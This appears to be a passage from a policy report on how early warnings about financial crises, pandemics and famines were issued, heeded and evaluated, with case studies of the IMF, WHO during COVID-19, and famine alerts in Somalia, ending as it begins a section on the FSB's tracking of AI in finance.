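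But secrecy had not made the IMF more candid before the crisis. The evaluation office compared the IMF's confidential Board briefings with its public statements and found them largely the same. In July 2007 staff were still privately raising their growth forecasts. Confidentiality helps people who are afraid to voice a concern, but most of the staff were not concerned. Robinson heard that some participants were defensive or uncomfortable discussing risks even in the Early Warning Exercise's restricted sessions.

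Private warnings are also easy to forget. Before 2008, IMF staff sometimes gave officials sensitive messages orally, and some of those officials later admitted to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that they could not remember them. The mission's concluding statement, the only written record, left these messages out. A published warning can still go unnoticed, since many of the same officials read only the summaries of the IMF's main reports, but it at least gives opposition politicians, journalists and a minister's own staff something to quote.

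Robinson thought the IMF could publish much more, because many of the subjects covered in the closed sessions were already being discussed elsewhere and he found little of the analysis especially confidential. He suggested that the IMF give its Board a summary after each session and perhaps describe the main points in a public speech. He noted that a 2013 article by Bessma Momani and colleagues on collaboration between the IMF and the FSB had also called for wider publication. Robinson would still keep the ratings of individual countries private, partly so that the staff who produce them can treat the work as purely technical.

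This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. Investors can respond to a low rating for one country by selling its assets, and a scenario about global interest rates is less likely to prompt a specific trade. The distinction is less clear when everybody can guess which country a scenario would hurt most.

Publishing the presentations after a delay would let outsiders count the exercise's misses and false alarms instead of relying on the one episode that Robinson described. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when they can no longer move markets much. If the IMF and the FSB did the same, some ministers might ask for milder wording because their successors might read what they had been told.

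## Pandemic warnings before and during COVID-19

Health bodies usually warn in public, whereas the IMF gave its clearest warning of 2013 behind closed doors, so outsiders can more easily follow what happens after a health warning. In general warnings, experts argue that a dangerous pandemic is likely sooner or later and that the world isn't ready. Specific warnings, like famine alerts, concern a danger in a known place. Governments received a prominent general warning in September 2019 and a specific one in January 2020, but many took no concerted action until March 2020.

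### A World at Risk

The general warning came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set it up in May 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. A United Nations panel had proposed a high-level council under the General Assembly, but a later task force recommended a temporary, independent reporting body instead. The Board could assess how prepared the world was, point out gaps and lobby leaders to close them, but it had no power over those leaders.

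For its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019), the Board reviewed the recommendations of earlier panels and commissioned seven papers on subjects such as financing and respiratory pandemics. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. The Board compared this with the 1918 influenza, which killed as many as 50 million people when the world's population was about a quarter of its 2019 size. This was a scenario rather than a forecast, and the Board gave no date.

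The Board called for seven actions and set indicators of progress for September 2020:

- Heads of government should pay for preparedness and carry out their existing legal obligations.
- The G7, the G20 and regional organisations should check whether members had kept their promises.
- Each country should appoint a national coordinator and run regular exercises.
- Donors and governments should invest in vaccines and treatments, and agree on how to share the genetic sequences of new pathogens.
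- The IMF and the World Bank should include preparedness in their assessments of countries.
- Donors should give more to the poorest countries and to WHO.
- The UN should settle who does what in an emergency, and WHO should develop ways to mobilise countries before it declares one.

Some of the indicators were easy to check, such as whether the UN had held two simulation exercises. Others, such as having "fewer, but better harmonized" coordination bodies, were too vague to show who had failed.

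The Board found that by July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 had worked out the cost, but none had fully funded its plan. The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build their defences, but had not monitored whether its members did so. Yet according to estimates the Board cited, most countries could have reached an acceptable level of preparedness for about $1 to $2 per person per year.

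There is little sign that governments had closed these gaps when COVID-19 appeared, less than four months later. On 9 March 2020 the Board asked for $8 billion immediately, partly for vaccines and protective equipment. Its next report, *A World in Disorder* (2020), described the world's systems as still "dangerously deficient and under-resourced". But four months is too short to build a laboratory network or pass a budget, so the 2019 report is a poor test of what a general warning can achieve.

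In May 2020, the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, asked for a review of the response to COVID-19. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, chose two former national leaders, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Helen Clark of New Zealand, to lead it. Their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published its main report, *COVID-19*, in May 2021. The report found that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had produced 16 reports on preparedness since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments and international bodies had never implemented most of the recommendations.

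Some earlier recommendations had been implemented. WHO created a dedicated emergencies programme in 2016, after Ebola. In 2017 several governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for early vaccine research. By 20 January 2020, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide, the coalition was already seeking out and sponsoring COVID-19 vaccine candidates. Both bodies were created just after a crisis, as Kingdon's account would predict. They had their own staff and budgets, so they could keep working after politicians lost interest.

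Preparedness was also hard to measure. Countries' own reports to WHO averaged 64 out of 100, and outside experts had also assessed about half the world's countries. The Independent Panel found that none of the rankings predicted how well countries handled COVID-19. The United States had the highest overall score on one academic index. The Panel thought the measures gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to act quickly. Part of the mismatch may come from the Panel's use of reported deaths, since countries with weak health systems probably missed more of them, but this does not easily explain the mismatch for the United States.

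### How WHO raises an alarm

WHO issues its alerts under the International Health Regulations, a treaty whose current version dates from 2005. Unlike the FSB's charter, the regulations are legally binding, but WHO cannot punish a country that breaks them.

A government that detects an urgent health event must assess it within 48 hours. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets at least two of four conditions: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

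WHO can look for outbreaks without waiting for a government to report them. Its software scans news and other public sources for signs of outbreaks, and WHO can then ask the country concerned to verify what it has found. *What went wrong in the global governance of covid-19?*, a commentary on the Panel's work, points out that the world first learned of Ebola, Zika and the COVID-19 virus through such digital systems, which the regulations permit.

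For the most serious events, the director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. A committee of outside experts advises on the decision after inviting the affected country to give its views. In early 2020 the regulations had no lower level of alarm.

### From the first signal to the declaration

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO for more information. A machine translation of the Chinese article appeared on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks, and WHO's scanning system picked it up. That afternoon, WHO's office in China also noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan describing 27 cases.

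*From outbreak to pandemic*, a news article based on an early WHO timeline, stated that China had reported the cluster to WHO. According to the fuller timeline that WHO (2020) published in June, its own office found the Wuhan statement online. Local doctors and officials had identified the cluster and published information about it, but WHO did not learn of it through a formal notification from the Chinese government.

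The delays below come from the dates in WHO's timeline and the Independent Panel's chronology. Some of the periods overlap.

| Step | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From Wuhan's notices to WHO learning of the cases | 30–31 December | 1 day |
| From WHO's first request for information to China's reply | 1–3 January | 2 days |
| From China's reply to WHO's alert to all governments | 3–5 January | 2 days |
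| From a Wuhan laboratory sequencing most of the virus's genome to publication of a full sequence | 2–11 January | 9 days |
| From WHO learning of the cases to its first mission to Wuhan | 31 December–20 January | 20 days |
| From WHO learning of the cases to the emergency committee's first meeting | 31 December–22 January | 22 days |
| From that meeting to the emergency declaration | 22–30 January | 8 days |
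| From the declaration to WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic | 30 January–11 March | 41 days |

WHO detected the outbreak and alerted governments within a week. The process slowed when WHO needed evidence from inside China, especially on whether people were infecting one another. On 14 January, WHO told reporters that limited spread between people was possible, but it also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. Chinese experts confirmed such spread on national television on 20 January, the day WHO's first mission began. *COVID-19 and China* (Lawrence, 2020), a chronology for the US Congress, raises concerns about how promptly China shared information and describes how Chinese authorities tried to discipline people who discussed the outbreak publicly.

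The emergency committee's 15 members could not agree on 22 January whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and the next day they split evenly. Several wanted more information before choosing between a full emergency and none. Tedros then travelled to Beijing. By the time the committee met again on 30 January, four countries outside China had evidence of person-to-person spread. The committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one that day.

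### Was WHO too slow?

The Independent Panel thought WHO could have been more cautious about the virus in January 2020. WHO advised governments on the balance of the evidence it had, whereas the Panel would have told them to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence showed otherwise. The Panel also judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It had said earlier, in its *Second report on progress* (2021), that it was unclear why the emergency committee had not met sooner.

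The main reply is that governments had given WHO little room to act. Its experts could enter a country only with permission, often after long negotiations. President Xi Jinping agreed to an international mission on 28 January, but China did not give final approval until 9 February. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) quotes Sirleaf as calling the problem "a question of resources, tools, access, and authority". The Panel's main report also blamed the regulations, which emphasise avoiding unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade.

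This reply explains some of the delays better than others. WHO could not inspect Wuhan's hospitals without China's consent, and better evidence might have persuaded the committee to recommend a declaration a week earlier. But WHO needed nobody's permission to advise governments to assume the worst. Tedros also did not have to wait for the committee to agree. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although his advisers had not reached a consensus. In January 2020, however, WHO still needed China's cooperation, so confronting the Chinese government would have been risky.

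False alarms were another concern, as critics had accused WHO of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared. WHO recorded 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018 and could hardly have treated each one as a potential catastrophe. The Panel's rule would avoid most of this problem because it covers only new respiratory pathogens, which are much rarer.

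The Panel had ties to the people it was judging. Its members included Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who had announced on television that the virus was spreading between people. The Panel said it did not intend to assign blame, which may help explain why its main report is much gentler on China's disclosure than on the regulations. Its criticism of WHO is still fairly direct for a review that WHO's director-general set up.

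### The lost month

When WHO declared the emergency, it knew of only 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee said it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. On 4 February Tedros told WHO's Executive Board that there was a "window of opportunity". Only a minority of countries responded with comprehensive measures, and the Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

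According to the Panel, many governments waited because they did not appreciate the threat or know what to do about it, and because waiting seemed less costly than acting while the danger was uncertain. The regulations did not require them to act after a declaration. The declaration may also have been confusing, because the committee called for strong measures but recommended no restrictions on travel.

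The Panel counted almost 900 technical documents that WHO and other public health organisations issued between January and mid-November 2020. It worried that this volume made it hard for governments to see which guidance mattered most.

Many governments took serious action only after 11 March, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning under the regulations, and WHO considered its January declaration the highest alarm it could raise. Using the better-known word sooner might not have led governments to act sooner. By March the world had about 118,000 reported cases and some hospitals were filling up, and governments may have been responding to that.

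The Panel examined 28 countries and found that those which recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively did much better. Several, including Singapore and Vietnam, had changed their emergency systems after SARS, a related disease that spread through Asia in 2003. Experience of SARS was helpful but not essential, since New Zealand also contained the virus and SARS had barely touched it. All these countries received the same declaration as the ones that waited, which suggests that the differences in response came mostly from the governments rather than the warning.

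The delay after the declaration probably did more harm than the delay before it. If cases doubled every five days, they would roughly triple in the eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration, and grow almost 300-fold in the 41 days between the declaration and WHO's use of the word "pandemic". The virus spread at different speeds in different places, but the calculation shows why February mattered so much. Governments that ignored the declaration on 30 January would also probably not have acted on the same declaration a week earlier.

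### What the reforms changed

The Independent Panel asked for two powers that would have made WHO less dependent on governments' cooperation. WHO could publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and investigate them in any country at short notice. International experts would hold standing visas, and countries would have to provide samples. The Panel also wanted countries to review one another's preparedness regularly, and the IMF to assess preparedness when it reviewed their economies.

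WHO's members did not grant it the power to investigate, so its experts still need a government's permission to enter a country. The members did amend the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease spreading widely and threatening to overwhelm health systems. This may prevent the confusion of February 2020, when governments seemed to be waiting for the word "pandemic". But it does not help when a committee thinks the evidence is still too weak to declare an ordinary emergency, as happened that January. The amendments also set up a committee of member states to help countries carry out their obligations, and it has no power to punish them.

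The World Health Assembly adopted a separate, legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The agreement covers subjects such as prevention, research and vaccine supply, and its text denies WHO any authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. Countries cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on sharing pathogens. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Ramakrishnan reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that in September delegates were still discussing what a country should do when it detects a dangerous pathogen.

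The annex would set up a system for sharing samples and genetic sequences quickly, in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. In January 2020 such a system might have shortened the nine days between the first sequencing work and publication. But a government would still decide what to hand over, and WHO would have no right to visit a hospital or laboratory to check. The reforms therefore mostly add duties to report and share. Governments would face a similar choice between reporting and inspection if they created a body to monitor AI developers.

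The United States has moved away from even these duties. It rejected the amended regulations in July 2025, so they do not bind it, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. WHO had no right of access to American laboratories even when the United States was a member, but the withdrawal removed one of its largest funders and makes cooperation with American health agencies less certain. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

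The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board is also closing. Its mandate ends in 2026, according to *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, its statement on its last annual report. That report, *A World on the Edge* (2026), calls for independent monitoring of pandemic risk. The Board had an obvious interest in the subject, but others have reached a similar view. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026), based on a survey, describes current monitoring as "fragmented, underfunded, largely self-reported or voluntary". A Health Policy Watch opinion article, *UN member states have an unmissable responsibility to better protect us*, urges governments to approve a broader monitoring system at a UN meeting in September 2026. It could track animal diseases and national preparedness together, but it would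 still depend largely on what governments chose to disclose unless they also agreed to inspections.

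## How to tell whether a warning changed anything

A warning that people heed can prevent the event that would have proved it right, so counting how often a monitoring body's predictions come true is a poor way to judge the body. Most governments ignored WHO's emergency declaration of January 2020, and the pandemic that followed showed that the danger was real. If governments had contained the virus, critics might have accused WHO of exaggerating, as they did after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

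Suppose a body issues ten correct warnings, meaning that harm would follow each of them if nobody acted. Governments act on six, and half of those actions avert the harm. Harm then follows seven of the warnings, and the other three look like false alarms. If governments had acted on all ten with the same success rate, five would look like false alarms. The body's apparent accuracy therefore falls as governments act on more of its warnings, from 100% if they act on none to 70% if they act on six and 50% if they act on all ten.

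**apparent false alarms = correct warnings × share acted on × share of those harms averted**

Real bodies also raise false alarms. If this one had raised five, an outsider in the first case would see 15 warnings, eight of them not followed by harm, and could not tell which three of the eight were successes. The body could claim all eight as successes, and its critics could call them all false alarms.

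Knowing how governments responded helps show whether a warning changed anything. In the first case, harm followed all four of the ignored warnings but only three of the six that governments acted on. The harm after every ignored warning suggests that the warnings were accurate, and the lower rate of harm after action suggests that acting on them worked. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups of warnings were otherwise alike. If officials mostly act on dangers that are easy to fix, action will look more effective than it would be against the rest. Governments might also have taken the same action without any warning, because their own staff were watching the same data.

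### From downloads to documents

Attention is the easiest thing to measure. *Central bank communication and financial stability* (Andersson, 2017), a set of European Central Bank slides, lists 3,121 downloads of the full version of the bank's November 2016 stability report. An article in it about bad loans had 867 downloads, and one about banks' business models had 153. A central bank can learn from such figures which subjects interest its readers, but not whether those readers were finance ministers or students. Germany accounted for about 18% of the downloads, and some of those may have come from the bank's own staff, since its headquarters are there.

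Press coverage is no better as a measure, and it tends to come late. For *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Rob Bailey (2012) interviewed 30 people who fund, deliver or forecast the need for emergency aid. One described struggling to persuade a reporter to visit Niger before the 2010 food crisis, when there were no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film. A count of media mentions would therefore rise when the crisis was already visible and a warning was no longer early.

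Compliance scores come closer to measuring action, but they can be high while the danger remains. Most FSB members had adopted the money market fund rules before investors ran on those funds in March 2020. The scores also work only for warnings that include a recommendation specific enough to check.

Interviews and surveys can pick up influence that leaves no public trace. When Robinson asked officials about the IMF's Early Warning Exercise, very few could name a policy it had affected. But people forget where they got an idea, and some have reasons to be polite. For *Rapid Real-Time Review DFID Somalia Drought Response*, DuBois, Harvey and Taylor (2018) carried out 73 interviews about aid from Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). Everyone's assessment was largely positive, but the interviews focused on the department and the organisations it was paying.

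Interviews are probably more useful for learning why a warning failed. One donor told Rob Bailey that a February 2011 warning about poor rains in East Africa was "not useful to unlock resources". He found that donors responded more to forecasts of deaths and malnutrition than to news about rainfall.

Documents give firmer evidence, because they have dates. A warning did not cause a plan that a ministry had drafted before the warning arrived. Influence is more likely if the plan cites the warning and changes afterwards. DFAT's *The Australian response*, an evaluation of Australia's aid during the 2011 Somali famine, lists the grants officials made in the months before the famine declaration and asks whether they should have committed major sums by then. This method requires records. One of Rob Bailey's interviewees complained that their field lacked "paper trails", so nobody could establish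 who had decided not to act, or whether anyone had made a decision.

### How markets react to stability reports

Statistical studies can cover hundreds of warnings at once. One of the most thorough, *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014), examined more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks between 1996 and 2009 to see how the share prices of banks and other financial firms moved afterwards.

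Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher describe their method most fully in a 2011 working paper, *Central bank communication on financial stability*. They used word-counting software to score reports and speeches for optimism, then sorted them into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic groups. They also estimated a counterfactual, which is how share prices would have moved if the central bank had published nothing. For each country, they took days at least 60 days away from any report or speech and estimated how financial shares normally moved with the world market, their own recent trend and a few other factors. They used this model to predict returns after each report or speech, then subtracted the prediction from the actual return to get the excess return. If the model predicts a rise of 0.2% and shares rise by 0.5%, the excess return is 0.3%.

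Shares moved in the direction of a report's tone by an average of 0.27% on publication day and 1.6% over 50 trading days. Nearly all of this movement came from optimistic reports, after which the cumulative excess return reached about 3%. After pessimistic reports, shares did worse than predicted in about 60% of cases over the first three or four days, but the average loss was not statistically significant and the pattern soon faded. The 2014 version concludes that optimistic reports raised share prices and that pessimistic ones had no such effect.

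This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to warn investors, but it doesn't necessarily mean that warnings are ineffective. Pessimistic reports usually followed unusually volatile markets, so investors may already have known the bad news. The software also graded texts against one another, so a "pessimistic" report was only among the gloomiest third and may have contained no real warning. It also ignored context, and Correa, Garud and colleagues later built a dictionary specifically for financial stability reports.

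It is also hard to tell whether the reports caused the movements. Central banks fix the publication dates in advance, so they don't time reports to respond to falling markets, as they often do with speeches. But they still choose the tone. If a central bank's economists correctly predict that banks will do well over the next few months, share prices will rise after their optimistic report even if no investor reads it. The first-day reaction is less open to this objection than the drift over the next ten weeks.

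Even if a report did move the market, that is weak evidence that it made anyone safer. The tone of the reports grew steadily more optimistic from 2000 until early 2006, while the weaknesses behind the 2008 crisis were building. If those reports pushed up bank shares, they influenced investors but probably did harm.

### How famine alerts work

Famine alerts are a better test of whether warnings reduce harm, because researchers can count the money that follows and estimate the deaths. Most alerts use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed scale with five phases. The Center for Global Development lists the death rates that go with them:

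| Phase | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Below 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | Below 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | 0.5–1 |
| 4. Emergency | 1–2 |
| 5. Famine | Above 2 |

An official declaration of famine requires evidence that an area has passed all three thresholds. At least 20% of people must have effectively no access to food, at least 30% of children under five must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. In an area with a million people, that is 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 a month. People are therefore already dying at this rate by the time a famine is declared.

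The actual warnings come earlier. A "famine projection" means famine is the most likely outcome three to four months ahead, and a "risk of famine" statement means it is plausible but not the most likely outcome. A committee of independent experts reviews declarations and projections.

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) follows the same protocols. The US government funds it, and created it about 40 years ago to help its aid agency, USAID, respond to crises. Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images, and they often predict major crises up to nine months ahead. Neither system can require donors to pay.

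### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

In the 11 months before the UN declared famine in Somalia on 20 July 2011, FEWS NET and a UN-run unit in the region issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings. An alert of 15 March, which the nutrition network ENN quotes, predicted "localised famine conditions" in the south if the worst-case assumptions came true. Aid agencies did not ask for more money, and donors gave little more. The UN appeal for Somalia had received $309 million by the day of the declaration and $625 million a month later.

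Warning signs appeared again during 2016, and in January 2017 forecasters projected famine. This time donors gave money without waiting for a declaration. Britain gave £170 million over the year, and by late October the total from all donors had reached $1.2 billion. Conditions never reached the official thresholds for famine.

The funding figures below come from *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, a 2023 brief from the Feinstein International Center. The lower estimate of deaths for the second crisis comes from *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023), and the higher one comes from *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

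| | 2010–11 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that preceded the surge in aid | Famine declaration, July 2011 | Famine projection, January 2017 |
| Aid in the four months before it | $94 million | $202 million |
| Aid in that month and the next three | $1,028 million | $570 million |
| Estimated excess deaths | About 256,000 (2010–12) | 44,700 (2017–18) or 79,600 (January 2017–June 2019) |

We can't attribute the whole difference between the two death tolls, some 180,000 to 210,000 lives, to early aid, because the two crises differed in other ways. The drought of 2010–12 came soon after another in 2007–08, before many communities had rebuilt their reserves. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the areas where famine struck and had banned most of the large aid organisations. Under American law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group, and aid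 to the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011.

ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* summarises an argument that agencies can respond to a warning in time only if they have staff in place, access, money, operational capacity and legal protection. In 2011 several of these were missing. The US government eased its legal restrictions around the time of the famine declaration, so the declaration may not be the only reason for the money that followed.

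Several things besides the warnings may have helped Somalia avoid famine in 2017. Britain already had a four-year humanitarian programme there, with a fund it could draw on quickly. Donors remembered the 2011 famine, and Somalis abroad sent home far more money than the country received in aid. DuBois and colleagues thought it reasonable to give the humanitarian response part of the credit for the absence of famine, but "impossible to definitively state" that it had averted one. Earlier in the same summary, they made a stronger claim, of the kind donors tend to quote, that British funding had "helped to avert a potential famine".

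The estimates of deaths are uncertain too. Somalia last held a census in 1975 and does not reliably register deaths, so both teams built statistical models from household surveys. Warsame and colleagues estimated deaths under actual conditions and subtracted the deaths they would have expected without a crisis, for example with measles at its typical 2014–16 level. The result was 44,700 excess deaths, but it could reach 163,800 under other assumptions. Ouchtar and colleagues used death rates from periods without drought as their baseline. Their 95% confidence interval for 2017–19 runs from 8,200 to 129,600. For the next drought, in 2022–24, they estimated 71,100 excess deaths with one baseline period and 104,700 with another.

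Both teams compared outcomes with a drought to outcomes without one. Measuring the effect of a warning would require comparing a drought that had a warning with the same drought without one, which nobody can observe. The teams' 2017 figures therefore show how many people died despite early aid, but not how many people the aid saved.

### Does money follow warnings?

The Feinstein brief compares funding before and after 16 statements about famine or extreme hunger in six countries, including Somalia, between 2011 and 2022. Funding rose after seven statements and fell after nine. The tenfold increase in Somalia in 2011 was by far the largest, and the brief argues that aid workers and journalists have wrongly taken it as typical.

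The brief also suggests that warnings affect funding more than declarations do, but its own figures support this only weakly. Funding rose after three of the four declarations, counting cases where experts judged famine likely but lacked some of the evidence. It rose after only three of the eight projections and "risk of famine" statements, and two of those three were in Somalia.

Simply comparing what happened before and after a warning can also mislead. In April 2022 forecasters warned of a risk of famine in Somalia, and aid rose from $366 million in the previous four months to $1,107 million in the next four. In August they projected famine, and aid fell to $431 million. The second warning looks like a failure only because its baseline is the $1,107 million that followed the first.

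Even the first warning may have had less effect than the dates suggest. Much of the new money came from USAID, which had been acting on internal messages from FEWS NET that went back to late 2021. Because the money appears in the funding records for May, a researcher with only the public dates would have credited the April statement. Country totals also don't show money that agencies move between districts, and donors told the Feinstein researchers that they settle most of their budgets long before a warning arrives.

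### Accuracy and pre-agreed triggers

The best evidence on a forecaster's accuracy comes from warnings that nobody acted on. In 2011 aid barely changed before July, so we can compare the forecast with what happened. The March alert predicted famine if the worst-case assumptions came true, and by July there was famine. A review that Rob Bailey cites called FEWS NET an "excellent and timely" tool in that crisis. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) also rates the warnings highly, though its staff were assessing their own work.

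Accuracy is much harder to judge when donors respond. The Feinstein brief lists three famine projections that forecasters issued separately from any declaration: Somalia in January 2017, South Sudan in December 2017 and Somalia in August 2022. No declaration followed any of them, so counting only declarations would give the forecasters zero out of three. In Somalia, donors had sent large sums both times. In South Sudan, total funding hardly changed. The projection there may have been wrong, agencies may have moved supplies to the right district, or nobody may have gathered enough evidence for a declaration.

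Rob Bailey blames slow responses mainly on officials' incentives. An official who pays for early action against a crisis that never comes has visibly wasted public money, while one who waits until children are starving is rarely blamed, because every other donor waited too. Pre-agreed triggers are meant to counter these incentives by having donors decide in a calm period to release money when an indicator, such as rainfall, passes a certain level. Bailey suggests starting with a small sum for planning, then funding things that are useful even if no crisis comes, and committing large sums only as the evidence gets stronger.

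How readily a trigger should release money depends on costs. Bailey uses estimates from a study for the British government. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action cost $85 million per drought and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action removes the need for an emergency response, it saves money whenever

**chance of crisis > cost of early action ÷ cost of emergency response**

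That gives a required chance of about 33% for Wajir and 13% for southern Ethiopia. Donors could therefore afford two false alarms for every real crisis in Wajir, and six or seven in southern Ethiopia. Bailey's own figures are three and eight, because he leaves out the cost of acting early in the real crisis. If early action works only half the time, as in the example of the ten warnings, the required chances double to about 66% and 26%. These calculations leave out the lives that early action saves. Counting them would justify acting on weaker evidence.

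Britain's response in 2017 is some evidence for arranging money in advance. DuBois and colleagues credit the existing fund and contracts with speeding up payments, though officials still decided when to use them. They also found that agencies could have done more in 2016. But they advised Britain to act on the probability of saving lives rather than on "quantitative triggers", and to listen to people on the ground as well as look at the numbers.

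The research on deaths supports both views. Ouchtar and colleagues found that excess deaths lagged a combined index of risk factors by a few months, which would leave time for a trigger to work. But north-eastern Somalia had relatively few excess deaths despite severe food insecurity. A trigger based on food insecurity alone might have sent money there when children elsewhere were in greater danger, although aid may be one reason fewer people died there.

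Triggers also make warnings easier to evaluate. If districts receive money when rainfall falls below 60% of normal, a district at 59% gets help and one at 61% does not. The two are otherwise nearly the same, so lower malnutrition in the funded districts across many such pairs would be good evidence that the money worked. When officials decide case by case, there is no cutoff around which to compare districts.

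### The loss of FEWS NET in 2025

Another way to learn what a warning system does is to see what happens without it. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, during the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid. It had published dozens of reports a year, but in the months that followed it published one, in May, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*. When it relaunched, FEWS NET called this "a brief pause". NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) puts the suspension at six months.

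The interruption is a poor experiment, because the same government was also cutting aid. The United States, once Somalia's largest donor, froze nearly all its humanitarian aid to the country in January 2026. The World Food Program had been feeding about 2 million Somalis a month with American help, and that number fell to 350,000. If more people die, researchers will struggle to separate the effects of missing information from those of missing food. The IPC and the World Food Program also kept publishing their own figures, so aid agencies still had some information.

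In the summer of 2026, FEWS NET stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who runs the charity Refugees International, told NPR that the US government did not want its own system to document the damage from its cuts. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and on 31 August it promised to resume reporting on all three in September.

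A funder can shut down a warning system and, whatever its motive, remove some of the data that people would use to judge the funder. Governments that receive warnings can do something similar. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Ethiopia expelled the IPC in 2021 after the UN warned of famine there.

### A design for evaluating warnings

A monitoring body could avoid many of these problems by planning how to evaluate a warning before issuing it. Each warning would need a date, a place or market, a period and a measurable harm. A warning that "risks in Somalia are rising" is too vague to be proved wrong, so the body could instead warn that "more than two people per 10,000 will die each day in this district at some point before July."

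The warning should also give probabilities, preferably one for each likely response. Suppose forecasters say in January that a district has an 80% chance of famine by July if aid stays the same, and a 30% chance if donors add $50 million by March. If the money arrives, reviewers use the 30% forecast, and if it doesn't, they use the 80% one. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, in which the outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better:

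**score = (probability − outcome)²**

If the money arrives and there is no famine, the forecasters score 0.3², or 0.09. With only the 80% forecast on record, they would have scored 0.8², or 0.64, which is worse, even though donors had acted on their warning. This does not fully solve the counterfactual problem, because if donors always responded, nobody could test the 80% figure. But donors will ignore some warnings, so over many warnings reviewers can check whether harm follows about as often as forecast under each response.

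The body should also keep a log of who received each warning and when, what it recommended, and what the recipients decided. Rob Bailey wanted agencies to record their reasons even when they chose not to respond. Asking recipients what they were planning to do before they read the warning would also help, since their answers are the most direct evidence of whether it changed their minds. Some officials will dislike leaving a record that could embarrass them later, so the body may have to keep the log confidential for several years.

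Finally, outsiders whose income does not depend on the body or its main funder should review the forecasts and the log. They need access to confidential warnings as well as public ones. They should also list the serious harms that the body never mentioned, because a log of warnings leaves those out.

Famines are common enough for reviewers to learn something within a decade. A global financial crisis may come once in a generation, so a body that watches for one should also predict smaller events along the way. The FSB, for example, could estimate the chance that more than a tenth of private credit funds will restrict withdrawals within a year. Reviewers could then see fairly soon whether its officials understand how the danger develops, although officials might predict such events well and still misjudge how bad a crisis would be.

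## The FSB's tracking of AI in finance, 2017 to 2026

On 1 November 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the FSB published a report on how banks, insurers and funds were using AI. By the end of 2026, AI was among its priorities for the coming year. The FSB published its main warnings in between, so outsiders can check which dangers it named early, whether anyone could measure them, and what it asked governments to do.

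### The 2017 and 2024 reports

Specialists from the FSB's financial innovation network wrote *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). They held workshops in San Francisco and Basel with financial firms, AI companies and large technology companies. Firms were already using machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following fixed rules, to price insurance, detect fraud and choose trades. The specialists had almost no data on how many firms used it, and described their work as "horizon-scanning".

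One of its concerns was that firms with similar models might act alike. If many firms relied on the same data and strategies, the team wrote, a shock could affect the group "as if it were a single node". Suppose 200 funds each use a model that sells shares when a certain news feed turns negative. If a false story appears in the feed, all 200 sell at once, and prices fall as though one large fund had sold. A regulator who examined the funds separately, as some did with financial firms before 2008, might find nothing wrong with any of them.

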